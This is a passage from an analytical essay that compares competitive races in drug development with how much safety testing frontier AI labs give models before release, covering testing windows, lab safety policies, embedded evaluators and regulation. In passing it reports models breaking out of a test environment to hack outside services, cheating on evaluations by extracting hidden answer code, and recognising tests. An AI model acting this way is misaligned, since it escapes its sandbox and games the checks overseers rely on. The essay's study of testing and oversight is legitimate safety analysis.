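At the same time, the FDA refused to convert sotorasib's approval into a regular one. In the confirmatory trial of 345 patients, sotorasib delayed tumour growth by about five weeks compared with chemotherapy but did not lengthen survival. Patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was receiving, and many patients assigned to chemotherapy dropped out early. The FDA's advisers voted 10 to 2 that the delay could not be reliably interpreted. The agency told Amgen to complete another confirmatory trial by February 2028.

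A company racing for accelerated approval has a reason to postpone a dosing study, since the first drug to confirm its benefit can make its rivals ineligible for that approval. But no internal documents from Amgen or Mirati show that they postponed their studies for this reason. Cancer researchers had also long chosen the highest dose that patients could tolerate, and the FDA had accepted this. The habit came from chemotherapy, where more drug usually kills more of the tumour. In 2021 the FDA began Project Optimus, a programme to make companies compare doses earlier, and it issued final guidance in 2024. As with the rotavirus vaccines, later companies had to meet a higher minimum standard of testing than the leaders had.

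### COVID-19 vaccines

Pfizer and its partner BioNTech began injecting volunteers in April 2020 and had US authorisation by 11 December. They saved most of the time by overlapping steps that companies usually take in sequence. Pfizer combined Phases II and III in one trial, which began on 27 July, the same day as Moderna's Phase III trial. Pfizer and Moderna also manufactured doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Companies normally avoid this because a failed trial would make the doses worthless.

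The trials were unusually large. Pfizer enrolled about 43,500 people and Moderna about 30,400, at least ten times the upper end of the FDA's typical range for Phase III. Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases and Moderna's about 94%. Widespread infection helped the companies finish quickly, because a vaccine trial can't finish until enough participants fall ill.

Governments reduced the penalty for coming second by ordering vaccines from several companies in advance. In July, the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised its vaccine. Under the stopping rule, these orders should have made companies less inclined to cut testing, though the urgency of the pandemic put pressure on them to cut it.

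Political pressure was a more obvious threat to testing. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. On 8 September nine companies pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase III trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. The pledge had no penalties and set no minimum length of follow-up. But each company had publicly promised not to take a shortcut that its competitors might have feared it would take.

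On 6 October, the FDA supplied the missing number in guidance that asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. The trials had begun in late July with doses three or four weeks apart, so no company could meet this before the election. After discussions with the FDA, Pfizer also dropped a plan to analyse its results after only 32 cases of COVID-19. It applied for authorisation on 20 November. The two-month rule probably protected testing more than the pledge did, because companies could not get around it.

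Russia had no such rule. It approved Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, when researchers had tested the vaccine on 76 people and Phase III had not begun. By the rule of three, a trial that small can be expected to reveal only harms that affect at least about 1 person in 25. In February 2021 the developers reported 91.6% efficacy, though outside scientists found inconsistencies in the data. No major safety problem unique to Sputnik V has emerged, but the early approval was still a gamble because officials could not have known that at the time. The vaccine's name recalled the space race, and the government presented the approval as a national victory, so this is one of the clearer examples of officials skipping a test to finish first.

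The Western vaccines did cause rare harms. US officials estimated in mid-2021 that males aged 12 to 29 had about 41 cases of heart inflammation per million second doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, or 1 in 25,000. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in about 3 people per million. About 21,700 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial, and only some were young men. The trials were too small to reveal either harm, even with another six months of follow-up.

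Researchers did lose some long-term evidence because of the speed. After authorisation, the companies offered the vaccine to participants who had received a placebo, since leaving them unprotected would have been hard to justify, and the comparison group shrank within months. A company without competitors would have faced the same demand to vaccinate the placebo group.

### Races that ended quietly

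Famous failures are a biased sample of drug races. Lawyers and congressional investigators obtain a company's emails after its product has harmed people, so nobody knows how often managers at companies with safe drugs wrote similar messages. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) also points out that even a drug's withdrawal does not necessarily mean the company or the regulator failed.

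Some close races have ended without a safety scandal. Merck's Keytruda and Bristol Myers Squibb's Opdivo, cancer drugs that release the same brake on the immune system, won US approval less than four months apart in 2014. Doctors knew from the trials that both drugs can cause serious immune reactions, and both became standard treatments.

In 2015 two cholesterol drugs that block the protein PCSK9 finished even closer together. Sanofi and Regeneron had been behind Amgen, but they paid $67.5 million for a voucher that shortened the FDA's review, though not the trials. Their drug, Praluent, won US approval a month before Amgen's Repatha. The companies later tested Praluent in 18,924 patients and Repatha in 27,564, and both drugs reduced heart attacks without a major new safety problem. Large trials were in the companies' interest because insurers were reluctant to pay for expensive drugs that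 had only been shown to lower cholesterol.

These examples can't show that racing is harmless, because most drugs stay on the market whether or not they had rivals. *Early Identification* reports that about 4% of new drugs are eventually withdrawn for serious harms that trials missed. If racing doubled the risk of withdrawal from 3% to 6%, 94 of every 100 drugs with close rivals would still stay on the market. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 750 drugs with close rivals and 750 without. At 50 new drugs a year, the FDA would take 30 years to approve that many.

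## What is known about testing time at AI labs

AI labs don't have to register their tests, and nobody counts failed models as they do withdrawn drugs. The closest thing to a public record is what labs disclose about the testing window, which is how long evaluators have a model before its release. Labs disclose it for some models, and usually only for outside testers. They publish much less about how long their own staff spend testing.

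### Reports of rushed testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but by 2025 some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times described the tests as less thorough than before, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and its testing of nearly finished models.

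The eight sources are good evidence that some testers had less time, but they may not have known why. The comparison with GPT-4 is also weak. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but its published account doesn't give the time each expert had with the model. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and few companies were selling anything similar, so the long test fits the idea that competition shortens testing. But GPT-4 was also a large step beyond earlier models, and testers probably had few ready-made tests for it, which may also explain why testing took so long.

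In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints from testers across the industry. Some said they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they ran out of attempts before they could finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, blamed the voluntary arrangement. Evaluators depend on the companies for access, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side". If he is right, testing windows are short because nobody can insist on longer ones. A race would make that weakness more harmful, but a company with no rivals could exploit it too.

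### Windows for particular models

The most reliable figures come from evaluators' reports and system cards, the safety documents that labs publish with new models. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and checked some entries by hand. In the table, UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent testing organisations. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

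| Model and release | Tester | Time with the model | Known limits | Who gives the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various | 6 months | Time per tester unknown | Press |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before launch | Unfinished versions | Lab (inferred from its dates) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not stated | Evaluator |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Lab |
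| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week for most of the work | Not stated | Evaluator |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Not stated | Lab (15 days), evaluator (3 weeks) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Not stated | Evaluator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days before launch | Early snapshot | Lab |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Not stated | Evaluator |
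| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Not stated | Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated | Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | No formal assessment | Evaluator |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Lab |

METR's testing time with OpenAI's models roughly tripled in the year to August 2025, from six days with o1-preview to three weeks with GPT-5, so these figures don't show a steady decline. In between, METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and two to three weeks with o3. The Financial Times report appeared in the middle of that year, and nothing suggests that competition eased over the year. METR's next window, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a week shorter.

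The largest proportional drop came between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview that September, but the two entries are for different kinds of testing. Expert red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, tested successive versions of GPT-4o as OpenAI trained it. METR evaluated o1-preview's ability to act autonomously and do AI research.

The British institute had about a week with two Anthropic models in late 2025, but only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. That model came just ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so it may have needed less new testing. But Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 12 days before release and decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Of all the entries, this one has the clearest evidence that a short testing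 window left the public without a test result.

The table omits models for which neither the developer nor the testers disclosed the length of the testing window. If labs are more willing to disclose long windows, the typical window is shorter than those listed. The table also can't include tests that never took place. METR's list of its evaluations, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, has no entry between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and GPT-5.5 was released during that seven-month gap.

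The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5 is the only recent model that may have reached this figure. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it is unclear whether METR kept its access until then.

### What testers can do in a few days

Outside testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can try standard prompts and run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a test that failed. With a longer testing period, however, the developer's staff have to supervise the testers for longer, the release may slip, and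 the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer describe the released version.

Caps on how much testers can use a model make short testing windows worse. If a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 attempts at a task, and testers are limited to 200 attempts a day, they have a 45% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in three days (600 attempts) and a 95% chance in 15 days (3,000 attempts). If the developer raised the cap fivefold, they would reach 95% in three days. Readers can therefore learn little from the number of testing days unless they also know the limits on access.

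METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes much of the improvement in its GPT-5 evaluation to better access. OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. An automated review of that text caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. In a survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had already given outside testers both early checkpoints and the final release candidates for o3.

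METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was unsuccessful despite good access. METR measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

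| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. With more days, it could have run more attempts, but it still wouldn't have known how to count the cheating. It instead used OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

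METR did this evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions to get that approval. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Drug companies also run their own trials, but they have to give the results to a regulator.

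### Rivals in written safety policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules on dangerous abilities. A new version, issued on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

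The clause covers safeguards, not the length of testing, and its conditions don't allow OpenAI to simply copy a careless rival. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Volunteers in the AI race game tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, and OpenAI reserves the right to respond to a rival in much the same way. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the same revision.

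Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, it had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In version 3.0, which removed that commitment, Anthropic argues that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

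Here a company has named its rivals as a reason for weakening a safety rule. None of the drug companies' released documents is as direct. Companies have a motive to blame competitors, since that sounds better than admitting a promise had become expensive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the competitive explanation leaves a lot out but isn't wrong (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is also open to doubt, because in Gan's model a lab that slowed down alone still reduced the risk, though far less than a common rule did.

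Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause doesn't show that it tests its models less, because the promise was not itself a test. The company said the new version was partly meant to make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now provides for published risk reports and outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a section on those reviewers' timing and access and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

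OpenAI began revising its framework again in the summer of 2026. In late September it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these proposals initial guidelines, and the company was still writing the framework that would make them rules. If OpenAI does make them rules, it will have set itself a minimum standard that applies months before release.

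### The Astra delay

The clearest case of a leading lab slowing down while its rivals continued came in August 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, meaning that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

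OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and said it would test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about cyber capabilities.

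Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also expanded the automated monitoring of its models, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

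OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. It released the model within days, about a month after the first warning. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so nobody outside the company can say how much of that month was delay.

A company under pressure from rivals could still have made this choice. After a serious incident, a developer learns that quality is lower than it thought and that another month of work would improve it a lot, so under the stopping rule the best time to stop is later, even in a race. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards at this level, and the company did not invoke its competitor clause in either August statement.

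OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in could have been expensive. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Labs compete for staff as well as customers, and if researchers prefer to work somewhere careful, competition for staff encourages testing.

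In the same week, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards it described. Its models had also got into outside systems during tests, because of an accidental internet connection. The two companies sell similar products in the same market, so competitive pressure alone can't explain why one paused and the other didn't. The difference may come from their safeguards, their recent incidents or their judgement, and outsiders can't check the safeguards well enough to decide which company was right.

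Both companies have also released some models to selected partners first. This limits the damage if a model turns out to be dangerous and lets the partners find problems before the public can use it. The company also gives up less than it would by holding the model back, because it can announce the model and perhaps start earning from it. The government seems to have pressed for the restriction on GPT-5.6, so a staged release doesn't always mean that a lab chose caution over speed.

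### Staff who asked for a slowdown

In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed it when Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

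The letter is evidence that people at the labs care about safety and that rivals make them go faster. OpenAI's scientists and managers know better than outsiders what the company would lose by delaying. But the signatories described general pressure and didn't identify a particular test that had been shortened. A lab can also gain from a rule that slows its rivals, and it can excuse its own speed by blaming the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

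Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), publicly supported him but stayed, and said he believed the company was trying its best.

Governments can add pressure to compete with other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". A lab that hurried for this reason might do so even if it had no domestic competitor.

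### Other reasons for short windows

Automated testing could shorten the testing period without weakening the tests. A program can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, while human testers might need weeks. OpenAI planned in its 2025 framework to combine automated tests with deeper expert reviews, The Decoder reported. But automation only helps with tests that already exist. Models now score so highly on many tests of hacking ability that those tests no longer distinguish between models, and writing harder ones takes time. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a responsible version of one such test would mean buying details of unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

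Labs also release models more often now, and many releases are modest updates. OpenAI released GPT-4o fourteen months after GPT-4. The eight later OpenAI models mentioned here, from o1-preview to Astra, came out three and a half months apart on average. A six-month test would have delayed most of them until the next was ready. An update to a model that testers already know may need only a short check, just as a new dose of an approved drug needs less testing than a new drug.

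A company's next model affects its current one somewhat as a patent's expiry affects a drug. Each month of testing uses up part of the short period in which the current model is the company's best, even if the company has no competitors. But rivalry is probably one reason labs release models so often. If so, racing shortens this period by making releases more frequent, and a study that adjusted for release frequency would understate the effect of racing.

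Computing costs are easier to separate from rivalry. Larger tests need more computing power, which the lab could otherwise use for training or customers and which outside testers may not be able to afford. A monopolist would need as much computing power for the same tests, though it might care less about how long they occupied its chips.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, running the same test for ten days reveals little more than running it for one. Even a developer with no rival would then stop sooner or try a different test.

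### Evaluators inside the lab

Another approach is to test earlier. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees.

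METR had already tried an assessment that was not tied to a release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). A rival's move seems to have raised a safety standard here, at least on paper. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo would send six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models,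 would spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

These periods are much longer than most windows in the table, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive. In early December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilot, because nobody had forced OpenAI to run one. A lab can easily match a rival's pledge, and outsiders will be able to judge the access only if evaluators may publish the terms, which Apollo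 obtained the right to do.

If this kind of testing spreads, the length of the testing period before release will become a worse measure of how careful a lab is. A lab that tests a model throughout training could need only a few days at the end, while another could give outsiders a month with the finished model and let them see nothing else.

### Missing comparisons

Every leading AI lab has close rivals, so researchers have no labs without close rivals to compare them with. Hill and Stein could compare ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, but no publicly funded body builds frontier models on the scale of the leading labs. Comparing 2023 with 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the models, the tests and the government's role also changed.

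A comparison within each lab would be more informative. Kao used drug approvals whose dates companies couldn't predict. Researchers could similarly ask whether a lab shortens its testing after a rival unexpectedly launches a strong model. They would need the release date and test plan the lab had set before the rival's launch, since the final dates don't show what it changed. Labs don't publish these plans. OpenAI has said its August pause set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but outsiders can't estimate how much without knowing the original schedule.

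Researchers also need a measure of how good a test was. The number of problems users report after release is a poor measure, because popular models get more reports, just as popular drugs get more reports of side effects. A lab could instead train a model to have several hidden dangerous behaviours and give it to testers who don't know what they are. The share found after 3, 10 and 20 days would show how much testing improves with more time, and the lab could repeat the exercise with different levels of access. Researchers could use the results to estimate how much testers would miss in the three working days they had for Claude Opus 4.6.

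## Which drug findings carry over to AI labs

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, racing to the bottom on safety "remains rare" in drug development, despite intense competition. The survey attributes this to regulators who reject badly tested drugs, the threat of lawsuits, and doctors, patients and insurers who prefer proven medicines. It argues that AI companies face much weaker versions of all three.

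The survey gives no drug data to support this. It relies on *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), in which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made the weaker claim that such races are "not ubiquitous" in industries like pharmaceuticals. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and market forces make established companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In a footnote, they allowed that trying to get far ahead may be a poor way to win a race, or that some unidentified factor may discourage carelessness. Either explanation might also apply to AI labs, which would then need less regulation than the comparison suggests.

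*The AI Risk Spectrum* also contains a counterexample. It lists OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, among products that companies kept promoting after learning they were dangerous. OxyContin had passed FDA review, and lawsuits bankrupted its maker only decades later. The case is mostly about marketing rather than testing, but it shows that all three protections can fail at once.

Kao found that trial design barely weakened after a competitor's approval, which fits the claim. But every company in her data needed a regulator's permission to sell its drug, so we can't tell from her results how companies would behave without that requirement. Older drug markets are better evidence of that.

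### Drug markets before required testing

The first US federal drug law, passed in 1906, regulated labels but required no tests. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes Clark Stanley, who sold a liniment as snake oil. In 1916 government chemists found it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

By 1937 many companies were selling sulfanilamide, an early, unpatented antibacterial drug. Salesmen for the S. E. Massengill Company reported that customers wanted a liquid version, so the company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Massengill checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its "elixir" but not its toxicity, and the product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Massengill paid a $26,100 fine and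 stayed in business.

Massengill skipped a brief, cheap animal test that no rule required but that would probably have revealed the danger. It is less clear that a rival was the reason. The company was competing for customers in a crowded market, but there is no good evidence that anyone else was about to launch a liquid version.

Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The rule's value became clear with thalidomide, a sedative that causes severe birth defects. A West German company began selling it in 1957, when the country had no comparable approval system. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data from 1960 until the harm became known. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, but fewer than 20 are known in the United States. Those cases happened partly because the American company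 had given the drug to about 20,000 people in loosely run pre-approval trials.

The 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe, and Congress added a requirement to show effectiveness in 1962. Expert panels then reviewed the drugs the FDA had cleared between those years. By 1984 the agency had classified 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with the rest undecided. So roughly three in ten had been on sale without adequate evidence that they worked. Controlled trials were still new when companies developed many of these drugs, so some of the failures reflect the standards of the time. Companies without rivals may also have left effectiveness unproven.

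In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the effectiveness rule had brought little benefit. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since 1962, and Peltzman saw no sign that those still being introduced were much better. He judged quality mainly by sales, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing a drug once they learned it didn't work. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins replied in 1975 that doctors often can't tell whether a drug works, since many patients recover whatever they take. Other critics pointed out that new drugs had also become scarcer in countries that had not changed their laws.

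The critics are more convincing about quality, because if buyers could identify useless drugs, the panels would not have found a thousand of them on the market. Peltzman's argument that regulation reduced the number of new drugs is stronger, since later comparisons with Britain also suggested that regulation caused part of the decline. But he was criticising the effectiveness rule, and his argument does little to undermine the safety rule. For AI, the same dispute depends on whether customers can recognise a dangerous model by using it.

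### Drugs and AI models compared

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter also led the research on FDA deadlines, so he knows the drug system's faults well. He and Ezell doubt that this system would transfer directly to AI, because it depends on several features of drugs and drug companies.

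| Feature | Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a release | The regulator | In the United States, nobody through formal licensing |
| Who sees the test data | The regulator sees detailed results | The developer largely decides what outsiders see |
| Who suffers the harm | Mostly people who take the drug | Users and people who never chose to use the model |
| Recall | Slow, and patients keep what they have | Fast on the developer's servers, impossible for downloaded copies |
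| Harm before release | Mostly to trial volunteers | Possible to anyone during training and testing |
| Change in the product | The same molecule for decades | New versions every few months, which customers can modify |
| Cost of a delay | Patients may go untreated | Users wait, often with a similar model available |

The FDA's veto keeps bad drugs off the market and also gives the agency influence over how companies behave. Companies run trials the way the FDA wants because they need its approval, and they protect their reputation with the agency because most of their profits come from new drugs. AI labs also depend heavily on their newest models, so a regulator with a veto would probably have similar influence over them.

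An AI regulator would know less than a drug regulator about what to look for. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and can estimate how often it occurs. AI testers have to imagine many of the possible harms before they can test for them. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Regulators would also need more staff inside or close to the labs. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers.

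AI models can also cause harm before release, which weakens the comparison further. An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves could steal an unreleased model, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. A regulator who examined only finished models would have been too late to prevent that break-in. The drug rule that carries over best may therefore be that a company needs permission before Phase I, when it first gives the drug to people. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI developers should need approval for large training runs, which would be a similar requirement. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval regulation for frontier AI and recommends preparatory steps before regulators apply it.

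AI companies can recall a product faster than drug companies can. In 1937 the FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down Massengill's elixir. Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone late on the day the government restricted them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). If a developer can withdraw a model within hours, it can reasonably accept a little more uncertainty at release than a drug company can. This doesn't apply to models that people can download, or to harms that are complete before anyone notices them.

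The short life of AI models makes both testing and follow-up harder. For a drug with ten years of protected sales ahead of it, an extra month of testing takes up less than 1% of that time. OpenAI's recent models have come out about three and a half months apart, so an extra month takes up more than a quarter of the time before the next release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. If a study of an AI model took five years, hardly anyone would still be using the model when it finished.

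A delay probably harms most AI users less than it harms a patient with an untreated disease, because those users can usually turn to a competitor's model. A model that finds software flaws is an important exception, since defenders may need it to fix those flaws before attackers exploit them. A lab's delay also protects the public less if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, whereas a drug company that delays a dangerous drug protects all its potential patients unless a rival's drug has the same fault.

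AI races may also have no end. Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual race in which companies keep hurrying to stay ahead. A lab that loses one round can try again with its next model, so coming second matters less, but the pressure never lets up, whereas it partly does for a drug company after approval. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assumes that labs see enormous value in reaching AGI first. The closer this assumption is to what labs believe, the less the evidence from milder drug races applies to them.

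### What current law requires

Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that most AI risk management was voluntary but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do.

| Law or programme | Timing | Main requirements | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Fines, but no approval |
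| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines, but no approval |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No approval |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Evaluate the most capable models; report serious incidents | No prior approval, but officials can restrict or recall a model |
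| US federal review | Framework finalised in August 2026 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | None formally |

California also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators when they release a new frontier model. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but the company writes most of that framework.

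None of these laws sets a minimum number of tests or days of testing. The EU comes closest. Its Act requires evaluations, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most of them. The Act also requires checks before sale for certain high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but a 2026 amendment postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

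Penalties are also a weaker incentive than the power to block sales. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies comply because they can't sell anything without approval, while large technology companies can budget for fines. Under New York's RAISE Act, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest of them takes in that much in less than a day. Bad publicity could cost them more, but only if someone discovers the violation.

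The states' rules may not last. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

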